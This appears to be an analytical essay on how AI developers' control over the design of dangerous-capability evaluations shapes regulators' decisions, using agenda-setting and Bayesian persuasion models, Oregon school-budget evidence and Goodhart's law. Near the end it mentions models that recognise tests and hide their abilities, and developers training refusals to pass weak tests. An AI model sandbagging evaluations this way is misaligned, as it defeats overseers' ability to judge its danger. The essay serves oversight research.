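# Agenda-setting power when AI developers design the evaluations they are judged by

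## Who writes the tests that AI models are judged by

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and governments have started to rely on the results. These tests, called *evaluations*, measure what a model can do or tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. Developers mostly decide which evaluations to run. They also decide what score should cause alarm and how much of the results to publish. If a regulator always chose the strictest option available, how much would it still matter who drew up the options?

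A household case has the same structure. A babysitter proposes three films for the evening, and the children's father, who worries about nightmares, always picks the mildest. The babysitter is the *agenda setter*, the party that decides which options reach the party that chooses. The three films are the *option set*. The *reversion point* is whatever happens if the father turns down all three, perhaps no film and an early night. If all three films are frightening, his caution helps only if he can live with the reversion point. Refusing is easier if it leads to an early night than if it leads to two hours of tantrums. The father also hasn't seen the films and ranks them by the babysitter's descriptions, which matters a good deal for AI.

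An AI developer can have both kinds of influence. It proposes the terms on which a model goes out, and it runs the tests that tell everyone else how dangerous the model is. (What happens when a regulator refuses every option depends on the law in force.)

Many large developers have published a *safety framework*, a document that sets out in advance the risks the developer tests for, its thresholds and its promised responses. A *threshold* is the test result at which the developer has said that stronger safeguards or a halt are due. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its first in December 2023 and describes it as a guide for identifying progress in capability and planning the company's response. Lawmakers in the EU and California have since based legal duties on these internal planning tools.

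The safety frameworks that AI developers write for themselves may be too vague to constrain them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words like "severe" without defining them in measurable terms. The criteria are harsh for a young field, and they assess what companies wrote rather than what they do. Still, if a threshold is vague, the developer can decide what it means after seeing the test result.

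### One evaluation, seven choices

Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes seven choices: which danger to look for, which tasks to set, how hard to push the model, how to score its answers, what result counts as alarming, what an alarming result triggers, and what to publish. In September 2026, Anthropic made all seven for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-6 Astra.

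Anthropic and OpenAI each defined the dangers they test for in their own frameworks. Anthropic distinguishes a model that might significantly help people with a basic technical background make a known weapon from one that might replace the handful of world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to make a new one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has nearly the same division, between novices with known threats and experts with novel ones. OpenAI also decided to use its biology tests to cover chemical weapons, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe.

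Nobody can safely test for this by having a volunteer build a weapon, so the tests use substitute tasks. Which tasks make sense depends on what holds attackers back. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mostly lack laboratory skill, especially the kind learned through practice, so its four tests for the novice case ask the model to troubleshoot experiments. Outside specialists wrote many of the questions, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, wrote a virology test that both companies use. But the developer decides which tests to use and which to drop. In September, OpenAI announced that it was retiring two of its tests for the expert case, and it introduced three new ones. Its reasons look sound. In one old test, a variable name gave away how many answers were right, and the other graded designs against another model's predictions instead of laboratory results.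 Astra scored far below the alarm threshold on both retired tests, so dropping them did not hide a worrying result.

*Elicitation* is the effort, through prompts, tools and training, to get a model to show its full ability in a test. A model that refuses dangerous requests will look harmless unless the tester gets around the refusals, so Anthropic ran its expert sessions and some automated tests on an earlier version without those safeguards. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. Results also depend on time and computing power. For a task of designing RNA sequences, Anthropic first gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and a million tokens (fragments of text). When it allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and supplied eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, the model improved on every measure. Testers cannot show that further effort would reveal nothing more.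 OpenAI calls its results a lower bound on what the model can do. The British government's AI Security Institute admitted in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to have found the limit of a model's abilities.

The choice of scoring rule can determine whether a model crosses an alarm threshold. OpenAI sets that threshold at 80% for a set of 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how. Astra answered 63% correctly, but OpenAI also counts every refusal as correct, since the model may be able to answer questions it refuses. This raised Astra's score to 90%, so OpenAI's rule made its own product look more dangerous. SecureBio, which also tested Astra before release, excludes refused questions. Applied to OpenAI's own results on the virology test, SecureBio's rule would give about 60%, between the raw score of 56% and the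 63% that comes from crediting refusals. Human graders can differ by much more. When Anthropic asked chemistry experts to rate the model's help from 0 to 4, two put it on a par with a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0.

Anthropic and OpenAI use different thresholds for an alarming score on SecureBio's test. Anthropic uses 22.1%, the average score of the 36 virologists SecureBio had take the test. OpenAI uses 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. A model scoring 25% would have been flagged by Anthropic but not by OpenAI. Both of September's models scored above 55%, so the difference in thresholds did not affect either result.

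The choice of threshold comes closer to affecting whether a model passes on a task from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, in which the model predicts how well altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble. Anthropic's threshold is the performance of a simple use of ESM-2, a freely available protein model, and Mythos 5.1 beat it. OpenAI's threshold is a correlation of 0.600 between prediction and measurement. ESM-2 scores 0.288 and Astra 0.528, so Astra fell short of OpenAI's threshold but would have easily cleared one like Anthropic's. The comparison is rough because OpenAI gave its model 5,000 labelled examples to learn from, which makes the task easier and a higher threshold reasonable, while Anthropic's threshold applies to a condition with no examples. OpenAI concedes that setting a threshold for its three newest tests "is difficult"; it relied on internal discussion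 and a survey of 14 outside experts.

These marks on single tests inform, but do not decide, whether a model reaches the framework's threshold. Mythos 5.1 beat at least one of Anthropic's marks on each of the two automated tests for novel weapons, but Anthropic still concluded that the model falls short of that threshold. It relied mostly on reports from expert testers, who found weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and guesses that the model presented as figures. That may well be the right call, since Anthropic had described the automated tests as necessary but insufficient evidence from the start. But the company whose product is at stake makes the final judgement, and in June Anthropic wrote that the same finding for the previous model was "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

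The next step is deciding what action to take. For help with known weapons, Anthropic's response includes filters that block dangerous exchanges in real time, controls on who gets an exemption, rewards for people who report ways around the filters, and security against theft of the model. The company also decides how strict the filters are. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company cut biology blocks on that public model by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in areas such as virology. Anthropic can also choose to be more cautious, as when it put extra limits on Mythos 5.1's use in risky biology research without finding that the model had crossed the higher threshold. The developer doesn't always choose the action alone. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, to a small group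 of trusted partners because the US government asked it to.

Developers describe their tests in a *system card* or model report released with the model, and they largely decide how much detail to include. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several such reports with STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met at most 5 of 19 for any test. A regulator who reads only the report has trouble telling a thorough test from a thin one. Some secrecy has a purpose, because published test questions can end up in a model's training data.

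### Designing, running and reporting

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues distinguish between developing an evaluation, conducting it and interpreting the result. Developing an evaluation includes setting out the theory of harm, the tasks, the elicitation method and the criteria for judging. Conducting it means applying these to a particular model. Interpreting the result means telling others what the scores were and what they mean.

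Different organisations can design, run and report a test. SecureBio designed the virology test, and OpenAI ran it on Astra. SecureBio also ran it, on versions that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI summarised the findings in its own system card. So an "independent test" may be independent only in its questions. Anthropic reports that it ran most evaluations of its September models in-house, with outside testers contributing to some of its decisions.

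Designing a test and running it are also hard to separate in practice. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that good elicitation can take repeated attempts on one specific model, so the person designing it needs nearly as much access as the person running the test. This makes it harder to hand design to outsiders without changing anything else.

### The case for leaving it to developers, and the case against

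AI companies have much of the expertise and data needed to write these tests. They know their models, can build versions without safeguards, and can start before a model is finished. Outsiders often get only a short window before release; the AI Security Institute's plan allowed one to two weeks for a standard round of testing and several weeks for a deep one. Outsiders could hardly write some tests at all. For example, OpenAI measures whether a model can speed up AI research partly by asking it to find 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments. Thurnherr and colleagues add that company-written tests are cost-effective, and that when a danger is near and no adequate test exists, whoever can write one fastest should do so.

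Having someone other than the developers write the tests has drawbacks too. Thurnherr and colleagues list three alternatives: government institutes writing tests alone, institutes working with hired experts, and third parties working on grants. Government work is expensive, joint work adds coordination costs, and grants leave public bodies with less control over quality. Outside evaluators who depend on developers for business also have a reason to keep them happy. Access can itself be a favour, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* thanks OpenAI for the opportunity to test.

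Developers, however, gain from a reassuring result, since a finding of danger can mean delay, extra safeguards and lost customers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) drew on a literature review and interviews with 16 experts. It concluded that policy proposals let companies choose which evaluations to conduct, and that existing tests seemed to serve corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the public interest. The research predates the laws now in force, and it documents an opportunity for bias but does not measure bias itself. Thurnherr and colleagues also argue from incentives. They think the risk depends on how serious the danger is and whether outsiders can check the result.

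The conflict of interest can do damage even if everyone is honest. Each of the seven choices has several defensible answers, and a team that leaned slightly towards the convenient one each time could reach a very different result from a neutral team. However, several choices in the September tests lean the other way, such as counting refusals as knowledge and treating a model as dangerous before the evidence is conclusive. The main questions are how large the net effect is and whether a strict regulator can undo it.

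Formal models can calculate the value of controlling the options, or the test, but only under assumptions that real developers and regulators may not fit. Drug trials provide measured results from an industry where companies have long tested their own products, but drugs and language models differ enough that the size of any effect may not carry over. AI laws specify what a regulator may choose and what happens after a refusal, but not how boldly anyone will use that power. Developers' records show which choices they made and later changed, but not what another test author would have done. The best evidence for that comparison comes from experiments with independent auditors and from tests written by someone other than the developer, and its value depends on how closely the setting resembles an AI company about to release a model.

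## What formal theory says about controlling the options

The standard model of agenda setting comes from work on school budgets. In the 1970s, 22 American states required referendums on local school taxes and budgets. Typically, school officials proposed a figure, and residents could accept or reject it but not change it. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much money officials could get from voters who would rather spend less. They assumed that officials want the largest budget they can get, that they know what voters want, and that the law fixes in advance what happens if the vote fails. Then the worse that outcome is for voters, the more money officials can get.

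One of their examples is a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the old bridge's condition doesn't affect how big the new one should be. In the model it matters a great deal, because people who cross a crumbling bridge every day will approve an extravagant replacement if the only alternative is keeping the old one.

### A developer at 20 and a regulator at 80

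Suppose a single number describes how strict the terms for releasing an AI model are, from 0 for no test to 100 for a ban. The developer's ideal is 20, since it wants some testing, if only to reassure customers. The regulator's ideal is 80. Each dislikes a result more the further it is from its ideal in either direction, so the regulator thinks a ban is as bad as a test at 60. The developer makes one offer, and if the regulator rejects it, the reversion point takes effect.

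The regulator, whose ideal is r, accepts an offer x if it is at least as close to r as the reversion point q is, that is, if |x − r| ≤ |q − r|. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes, so the proposer doesn't have to make the offer slightly better for the voter than the reversion point.) The developer then makes whichever acceptable offer is closest to 20.

If refusal means no test, q is 0, which is 80 points from the regulator's ideal. Nothing on the scale is further away, so the regulator would accept any offer, and the developer proposes its own ideal, 20. If refusal means a ban, q is 100, only 20 points from the regulator's ideal. The regulator now rejects anything below 60, so the developer offers 60. Each party's preferences are the same in both cases, but the results are 40 points apart.

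Even with a ban behind it, the regulator doesn't get 80. It gets 60, which it likes no better than the ban, so the developer has taken everything there was to gain from a deal. Other reversion points give other results:

| If refusal leads to | The regulator accepts | The developer offers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no test) | anything | 20 |
| 20 | 20 to 100 | 20 |
| 50 | 50 to 100 | 50 |
| 80 | only 80 | 80 |
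| 90 | 70 to 90 | 70 |
| 100 (a ban) | 60 to 100 | 60 |

The last column peaks at 80, so the best fallback for this regulator is a test at 80 that the law imposes unless both sides agree on something else. A default test at 70 would also be better for the regulator than a ban.

Romer and Rosenthal gave a similar warning about bills, then before the US Congress, to review federal programmes from a zero budget every five years. The bills' backers wanted to discipline agencies. But if a committee is unwilling to let a programme close, a default of zero lets the agency set its own budget, and spending may rise. This was speculation beyond their formal model, but it is a reason not to assume that the harshest default gives the regulator the most control.

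### What a menu adds

A developer could also offer several options at once, and a regulator might always take the strictest. Suppose refusal means no test and the options are 5, 10 and 20. The regulator takes 20, the same result the developer would have got by offering only 20. Adding more options doesn't change this unless one exceeds 20, so the developer still controls the result by choosing the strictest option to offer.

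If refusal means a ban, the top of the menu has to reach 60. A menu of 20, 40 and 55 fails, because this regulator would rather ban the model than accept 55. A menu of 20, 40 and 60 succeeds, and its first two entries are decoration. So the threat of refusal does all the work. (A regulator that counted the ban as an option and followed the rule literally would ban every model. The rule is only of use to a regulator that is reluctant to refuse, and such a regulator gets the least out of it.)

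That reluctance can be reasonable. A ban may deprive hospitals and businesses of a useful tool, provoke a lawsuit or anger the government. Let c be the regulator's extra loss from these effects, in points on the same scale. Refusing now leaves the regulator 20 + c points short of its ideal, so it will accept anything down to 60 − c. If c is 15, the developer offers 45. Once c reaches 40, the developer gets its ideal of 20, and the power to ban no longer constrains it.

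Doubt about whether courts would uphold a ban has the same effect. Suppose they would uphold it three times in four, and otherwise the model would be released untested. By refusing, the regulator then loses 35 points on average (three quarters of 20 plus a quarter of 80), so the developer can again offer 45.

These calculations cover a single decision. A regulator that will face the same companies for years might accept a loss by refusing one offer in order to get better offers later.

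### When the developer can't read the regulator

So far the developer has known what the regulator would accept. Now suppose that only the regulator knows its own ideal, which is 55 with a chance of nine in ten and 65 otherwise, and that refusal means a ban. The milder regulator would accept anything down to 10, and the stricter one anything down to 30. The developer can offer 30, which either would accept, and end up ten points from its ideal. Or it can offer its ideal, 20, and run a one-in-ten risk of a ban, for an average loss of 8 points. If a ban also brings lost sales worth more than 20 points, offering 30 is better for the developer, so even the milder regulator gets that offer.

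A regulator gains when the developer is unsure which offers the regulator will accept, particularly if a ban would hurt the developer badly. When the developer knows the regulator's limit, it never makes an offer that fails, so the losses it would suffer from a ban make no difference.

Uncertainty also gives the developer a reason to offer a menu. If it offers a choice of 20 or 90, the milder regulator is 35 points from each and so is willing to take 20, while the stricter one prefers 90. The developer then loses 7 points on average, less than with either single offer, and does not risk a ban. A regulator that always took the strictest entry would choose 90 in both cases, and the menu would no longer benefit the developer. The simple rule therefore has some value here, though a developer that foresaw it would go back to single offers.

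The example is a version of one in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner 2023), which studies repeated offers. Repetition need not help the regulator. If the developer opens at 20 and everyone expects it to retreat to 30 in the end, even the milder regulator will hold out, and the developer does no better than if it had offered 30 at the start. But the developer can instead open with an offer of about 90, which only the stricter regulator accepts. A refusal shows that the regulator is the milder kind, and from then on the developer offers only 20.

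Ali and colleagues call this leapfrogging. They prove that, under certain conditions, it lets a patient proposer do about as well as one that could commit to a plan in advance. The same game can also have a different equilibrium (a pattern of play that neither side gains by departing from), in which the proposer keeps compromising and the chooser gets close to its ideal unless that ideal is extreme. Which equilibrium occurs depends on what each side expects of the other, so the theory leaves open whether extra rounds of talks would help an AI regulator. Leapfrogging would also require a company to open with far stricter terms than it wants, which seems unlikely in practice.

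The regulator may know less than the developer about what would happen if it refused a proposal. Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, extended the model to a case where only the proposer knows what refusal would bring, so voters can infer something about it from the offer. A developer with private plans to launch in another country if the regulator turned it down would be in the proposer's position.

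### Amendments and rival proposers

The proposer's power depends on the chooser having to take the offer or leave it. If the regulator can amend the developer's offer of 60 before accepting it, the regulator changes it to 80 and the developer loses its advantage. But amending a test is harder than changing a figure in a budget, because someone at the regulator has to be able to write a better test. A right to amend is therefore of little use to an agency without skilled staff and access to the model.

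A rival proposer can also reduce the developer's control over the outcome if it wants something different. Suppose a public safety institute with an ideal of 90 can put its own option next to the developer's. If the institute proposes 90, the developer has to offer at least 70 to compete. If the institute then proposes 85, the developer needs to offer 75, and the proposals end up near 80. Adding a second developer that also wants 20 helps much less. If the regulator approves each company's plan separately, neither company needs to make a better offer than the other.

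Romer and Rosenthal left open whether competition for the proposer's role would bring the outcome all the way to what voters want. Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, tested competing proposals in laboratory games with three-person committees. The results suggest that simply duplicating a bureau's functions isn't enough to achieve this.

### Several issues and several votes

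A biological evaluation can be strict on some of its seven choices and lenient on others, and people who agree on one choice may disagree on another. When a group decides by majority, such disagreement can give the agenda setter almost total control over the outcome.

Suppose three board members must choose among four testing plans, W, X, Y and Z, which the developer prefers in that order. The first member ranks them Z, W, X, Y. The second ranks them X, Y, Z, W, and the third Y, Z, W, X. Plan Z is the default. The developer proposes Y, and the second and third members vote for it over Z. It then proposes X, which the first and second prefer to Y. Finally it proposes W, which the first and third prefer to X. The board ends up with the developer's favourite, W, although all three members prefer Z to W.

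In 1976 McKelvey showed that an agenda setter can reach any result in this way when there are enough issues in play and voters look only one vote ahead. For years theorists thought far-sighted voters were better protected. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* weakened that view by allowing for the wider range of voting procedures that Congress uses. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) went further by letting the setter adapt each proposal to the last vote. In its four-plan example, if the board rejects Y in the first of three rounds, the remaining two rounds will take it from Z to Y and then to X. If it accepts Y, they will take it to X and then to W. The first vote is therefore in effect a choice between X and W, and a far-sighted majority prefers W.

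*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that, with enough rounds of voting, the agenda setter gets her favourite policy if, for every other policy, there is some alternative that both she and a majority prefer. In the standard model of voting over several issues, this condition almost always holds when there are three or more dimensions. The setter does best with a moderate number of rounds, and earlier work found that an unlimited right to reopen the question severely limits her power.

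How much of this applies to an AI regulator depends on who decides. The trick requires a majority whose preferences run in a circle, so it does not work on a single official with consistent preferences. A developer also cannot lead a regulator with a veto, step by step, to an outcome the regulator likes less than the reversion point. The developer can still concede on the points that matter least to it, for example by publishing more while holding out for a lenient threshold. The full danger arises when several people vote, as in a legislature writing the law, an agency's board or a group of governments agreeing on a common test.

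### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon was a good place to test the one-line model because the fallback varied between districts for old and somewhat arbitrary reasons. Each district could levy a certain amount, its tax base, without a vote. This amount was based on the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. Anything more needed the voters' approval. Districts that started with a small base still had a low fallback decades later, often zero. In 1989, 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no tax base and had to ask voters for money every year (Education Week, 1989). In several cases voters refused and schools shut.

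Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that held budget votes for the 1971–72 school year. They controlled for family income, the local tax cost of an extra dollar per pupil, and the number of pupils per family. They estimated that a fallback budget below about $211 a pupil was too low to keep schools open. Officials in districts just below that line proposed budgets 14.3% higher than those proposed in districts just above it. Officials therefore asked for more where rejecting the proposal would have closed the schools, which fits the model.

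The votes were also fairly close, as one would expect if officials pushed towards the limit of what voters would accept. The average yes vote on the first proposal was about 53.5%. Voters passed the first proposal in 69 districts, the second in 25, the third in 13, and the fourth in four.

Voters gained little by rejecting a budget once. Of the 42 districts where the first proposal failed, 16 put the same budget to the voters again, three raised it, and only ten cut it by more than 2%. Ladha and colleagues suggest that later votes may have brought out more supporters, and that some opponents may have changed sides as closure came nearer. An AI regulator under pressure to settle before a launch date could be in the same position.

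Voters' ignorance of state aid seems to have helped officials even more than the threat of closure did. The aid averaged about $229 a pupil, but residents voted as though it didn't exist, which Ladha and colleagues estimate added roughly 30% to proposed budgets.

Districts with a low fallback may differ from the others in ways the study didn't measure, so a later change in the law gives better evidence. In 1987 Oregon's voters approved a "safety net", which let a district whose proposal failed keep at least the previous year's budget. This changed the fallback, but officials still wrote the proposals. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal compared budgets before and after the change and found that it "sharply limited" officials' ability to use the fallback as a threat to win approval for relatively large budgets.

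The model fits large school districts better than small ones. *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions* (1992) examined 544 districts in New York State. Large districts behaved more like the model's budget-maximisers, while proposals in small ones came closer to what the median voter (the one with half the electorate on either side) wanted. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* likewise found that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks to extract more spending than voters wanted. Perhaps small-town officials find it harder to bluff voters they meet in daily life. If so, the distance between a multinational AI company and a regulator would favour the company.

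### Resistance in the laboratory

In the model, a proposer with a monopoly finds the options that voters prefer to the fallback and imposes the one she likes best. Eavey and Miller (1983) tested this experimentally in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control* and found that proposers couldn't simply impose their favourite. The monopoly put them in a position to bargain with the voting group, but the group resisted more than the theory predicts.

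Other experiments found less resistance. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reported that, within a range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone seems to be enough to control a group's decision. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote on a known series of proposals in an order set by a chair. Chairs arranged the order to suit themselves, and members did little to punish them, because chairs returned favours more often than other members did.

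The offer of 60 in the worked example is fragile in this way. At 60 the regulator is indifferent between the offer and a ban, so a little resentment would be enough to make it refuse, and a prudent developer would offer 65 or 70. It is hard to say whether officials would resist as much as Eavey and Miller's subjects. Officials have to give lawful reasons for refusing, while an experimental subject can refuse out of pique and lose little by it, but officials also have a reputation for firmness to protect.

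### Where a safety review differs from a vote

Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, conceded that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. To predict anything with it, a researcher must specify what the setter and the voters want, what the rules are, how far ahead voters look, and who knows what. A safety review differs from a school vote on several of these points.

An AI company's goals are more mixed than those of a school superintendent who wants more money. The company wants revenue and speed, but it also wants to avoid being blamed for a disaster, and some choices in the September 2026 tests were stricter than they had to be. If a developer's ideal is 70 instead of 20, it offers 70 when refusal means a ban, and its control over the options does much less harm.

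Oregon's officials also could not change the reversion point, but an AI developer can, where the law allows, by launching before the regulator has decided. Refusal then means withdrawing a product that people already use, which is likely to be harder for the regulator than blocking one that has not launched. However, Oregon's voters could only say yes or no, whereas a regulator may be able to ask for further tests or attach conditions, which is a partial power to amend.

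The largest difference is that a regulator cannot directly see how strict a test is. Voters see a school budget as a sum of money printed on a ballot, and Oregon's voters still overlooked state aid worth nearly a quarter of the average proposal. The regulator has to judge strictness from the design of the test and from results that the developer may have produced itself. If a developer can pass off a test with a strictness of 30 as one with a strictness of 60, it can satisfy even a regulator who is ready to ban the model.

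## What formal theory says about controlling the test

Even if the regulator can set any rule, the developer can still influence the decision through the evidence. How much the developer gains depends on what the regulator knows about the test.

### A test built to persuade

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, begin with a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full result. If the investigation always found the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones.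 Each of these 60 is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts them all, even though she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and why.

Suppose that 60% of AI models are safe, and that a regulator approves a model only if it is at least 90% confident the model is safe. The developer wants approval either way. It designs the test, and the regulator sees both the design and the result. Before the test, neither side knows whether a particular model is safe.

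Without a test, the regulator is only 60% confident that a model is safe, so it refuses every model. With a perfect test, it approves the 600 safe models in every 1,000. The developer can get more approvals with a test that also passes some unsafe models. If the test passes every safe model and a share f of the unsafe ones, the regulator's confidence that a passing model is safe is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4f), which is at least 0.9 as long as f is no more than 1/6. The developer's best test therefore passes every safe model and one in six unsafe ones, and the regulator approves 600 safe models and about 67 unsafe ones in every 1,000.

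The developer's best test passes every safe model, because failing one would lose the developer an approval and make a pass less convincing. If the test passed more than one in six unsafe models, the regulator would be less than 90% confident that a passing model was safe, and would refuse every model that passed.

The regulator gains nothing from this test. A 90% standard makes sense if approving an unsafe model does nine times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. The harm from 67 unsafe models then cancels out the benefit of 600 safe ones, so the regulator would have done just as well by refusing every model. In the earlier example, the regulator at 80 likewise gained nothing by accepting an offer of 60.

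Whoever approves the model can do better by raising the *standard of proof*, the confidence in the model's safety required for approval. If that standard is 99%, the test that best serves the developer passes only about one in 66 unsafe models.

| Standard of proof | Share of unsafe models that pass | Unsafe models approved per 1,000 tested |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64% | 257 |
| 80% | 38% | 150 |
| 90% | 17% (one in 6) | 67 |
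| 95% | 8% | 32 |
| 99% | 1.5% (one in 66) | 6 |

The developer responds to a stricter standard with a more accurate test, so the regulator approves fewer unsafe models and still approves all 600 safe ones in every row. But the regulator has to be able to commit to the stricter standard. If 90% confidence is actually enough for the regulator, it will be tempted to approve a model that falls short of the standard but reaches 92%, and a developer that expects this won't design the better test. At a standard of 60% or lower, the developer doesn't need an informative test, because the regulator would approve every model without one.

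### What the regulator has to know

The calculation assumes that the regulator knows the test's error rates. Suppose the developer claims that its test passes one in 66 unsafe models, when it actually passes one in six. A regulator with a 99% standard that believes the claim will approve the models that pass, although only 90% of them are safe. If the test actually passes every model, only 60% of the approved models are safe.

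Kamenica and Gentzkow think their assumptions are reasonable where outsiders can see a study's design and check its results, and they give registered drug trials as an example. They also show that the sender doesn't have to report everything. If a developer can withhold results but can't fake them, and the regulator knows which test it ran, the outcome is the same as with full reporting. No other form of communication would give the sender a larger gain, so a developer can get at most 67 unsafe approvals per 1,000 from a rational regulator with a 90% standard, unless the regulator is mistaken about the test.

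Error rates are hard to establish for AI tests, because measuring how often a test passes unsafe models requires unsafe models to try it on. To be 95% sure that a test passes no more than one in six unsafe models, a regulator would need to see it catch 17 in a row. To be equally sure that it passes no more than one in 66, the regulator would need to see it catch 197 in a row. A regulator would probably struggle to find 197 models known to be capable of helping to design a new biological weapon.

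A regulator might instead learn the error rates from experience. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) studies a receiver who must work out the sender's scheme over repeated rounds. But an AI regulator sees few releases, and the tests change between them, as when OpenAI replaced some of its biology tests in September 2026.

Before any formal test, the developer may also know more about its model than the regulator does, so the standard of evidence affects which models the developer submits. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) point out that a lower standard encourages drug companies to run more trials of drugs that are less likely to work. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) work out how a regulator should set its statistical threshold if it expects this behavior, and check their model against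 data on drug approvals.

Suppose a round of tests costs $1 million and approval is worth $100 million. A developer that knows its model is unsafe still gains, on average, by submitting it if the chance of passing is better than one in 100. One in six and one in 66 are both better than that, so even the 99% standard would not deter the developer. False passes must be rarer when tests are cheaper to keep developers from submitting unsafe models.

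### A standard of proof and a pass mark

Some regulators may have no power to set a standard of proof and may only be able to raise the *pass mark*, the score a model must reach on a test the developer has chosen. Unlike a stricter standard of proof, which forces the developer to bring better evidence, a higher pass mark only demands a higher score on the same test.

On a safety test where a high score is supposed to mean a low hazard, score and hazard might be *jointly normal*, which means that each follows a bell curve and that expected hazard falls in a straight line as the score rises. If both are measured in standard deviations from the average (about two thirds of models lie within one standard deviation of it) and their correlation has a strength of r, a model with score s has an expected hazard of −r × s.

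With a correlation of 0.3, raising the pass mark by one standard deviation lowers the expected hazard of a model that only just passes by 0.3 standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.9, the same change lowers it by 0.9. (The average hazard of all the models that pass falls by somewhat less, but the difference shrinks as the mark gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive this limit for tests whose errors vary less than the quantity they measure.)

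The regulator therefore has to raise the pass mark by three standard deviations on the weak test to get the same safety gain as raising it by one on the strong test. If half of all models passed each test to begin with, about 16% would still pass the strong test after its mark was raised, but only one in 740 would pass the weak one, so a strict regulator with a weak test would block almost every model for a modest gain in safety.

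A standard of proof changes the developer's incentives, giving one that wants approvals a good reason to use the strong test. Suppose the most hazardous 40% of models count as unsafe, and the regulator wants to be 90% confident that even the lowest-scoring model it approves is safe. With the strong test, the pass mark can be a third of a standard deviation above the average score, and 37% of models pass. With the weak test, the pass mark has to be 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and about one model in 1,600 passes. If the regulator wants 99% confidence, a fifth of models pass the strong test and practically none pass the weak one.

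If the regulator can only set the pass mark, the developer may prefer the weak test. Suppose the mark is the average score, so half of all models pass whichever test the developer uses. A developer that suspects its model's hazard is two standard deviations above average would expect about a 26% chance of passing the weak test, but less than one chance in 50,000 of passing the strong one. A model with a hazard two standard deviations below average would do better on the strong test, which it is almost certain to pass, than on the weak test, where its chance is 74%.

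Developers can also have a financial reason to prefer the weak test. A model that is good at troubleshooting laboratory work is useful to honest biologists but dangerous if misused. To do well on a strong test, the developer has to remove some of that ability or pay for effective safeguards. On a weak test, it might only have to train the model to refuse questions worded like the ones in the test. A developer may also choose a weak test without any cynical motive, simply because it is quicker and cheaper to run.

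The calculation also assumes that the link between score and hazard stays the same once developers start aiming for the mark. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether a stricter mark helps depends heavily on how common very large errors are. If the errors follow a bell curve, a stricter mark keeps helping. If huge errors are much more common than that, a very high score is more likely to come from an error than from real quality, and raising the mark further can become useless or harmful. For such cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang roughly estimate that with a correlation of 0.9 between score and quality, selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation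 of 0.99995.

Errors that depend on the hazard itself can be even worse. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the true goal falls towards its lowest possible value as the mark rises. AI models that could recognise tests and hide their abilities might produce such errors, because the most capable models would be best at looking harmless. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that evaluating AI may differ enough from other kinds of evaluation to deserve its own game-theoretic study.

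### Who decides when to stop testing

A developer can choose when to stop testing so that exactly one unsafe model in six passes, even though it probably can't design a test with that pass rate.

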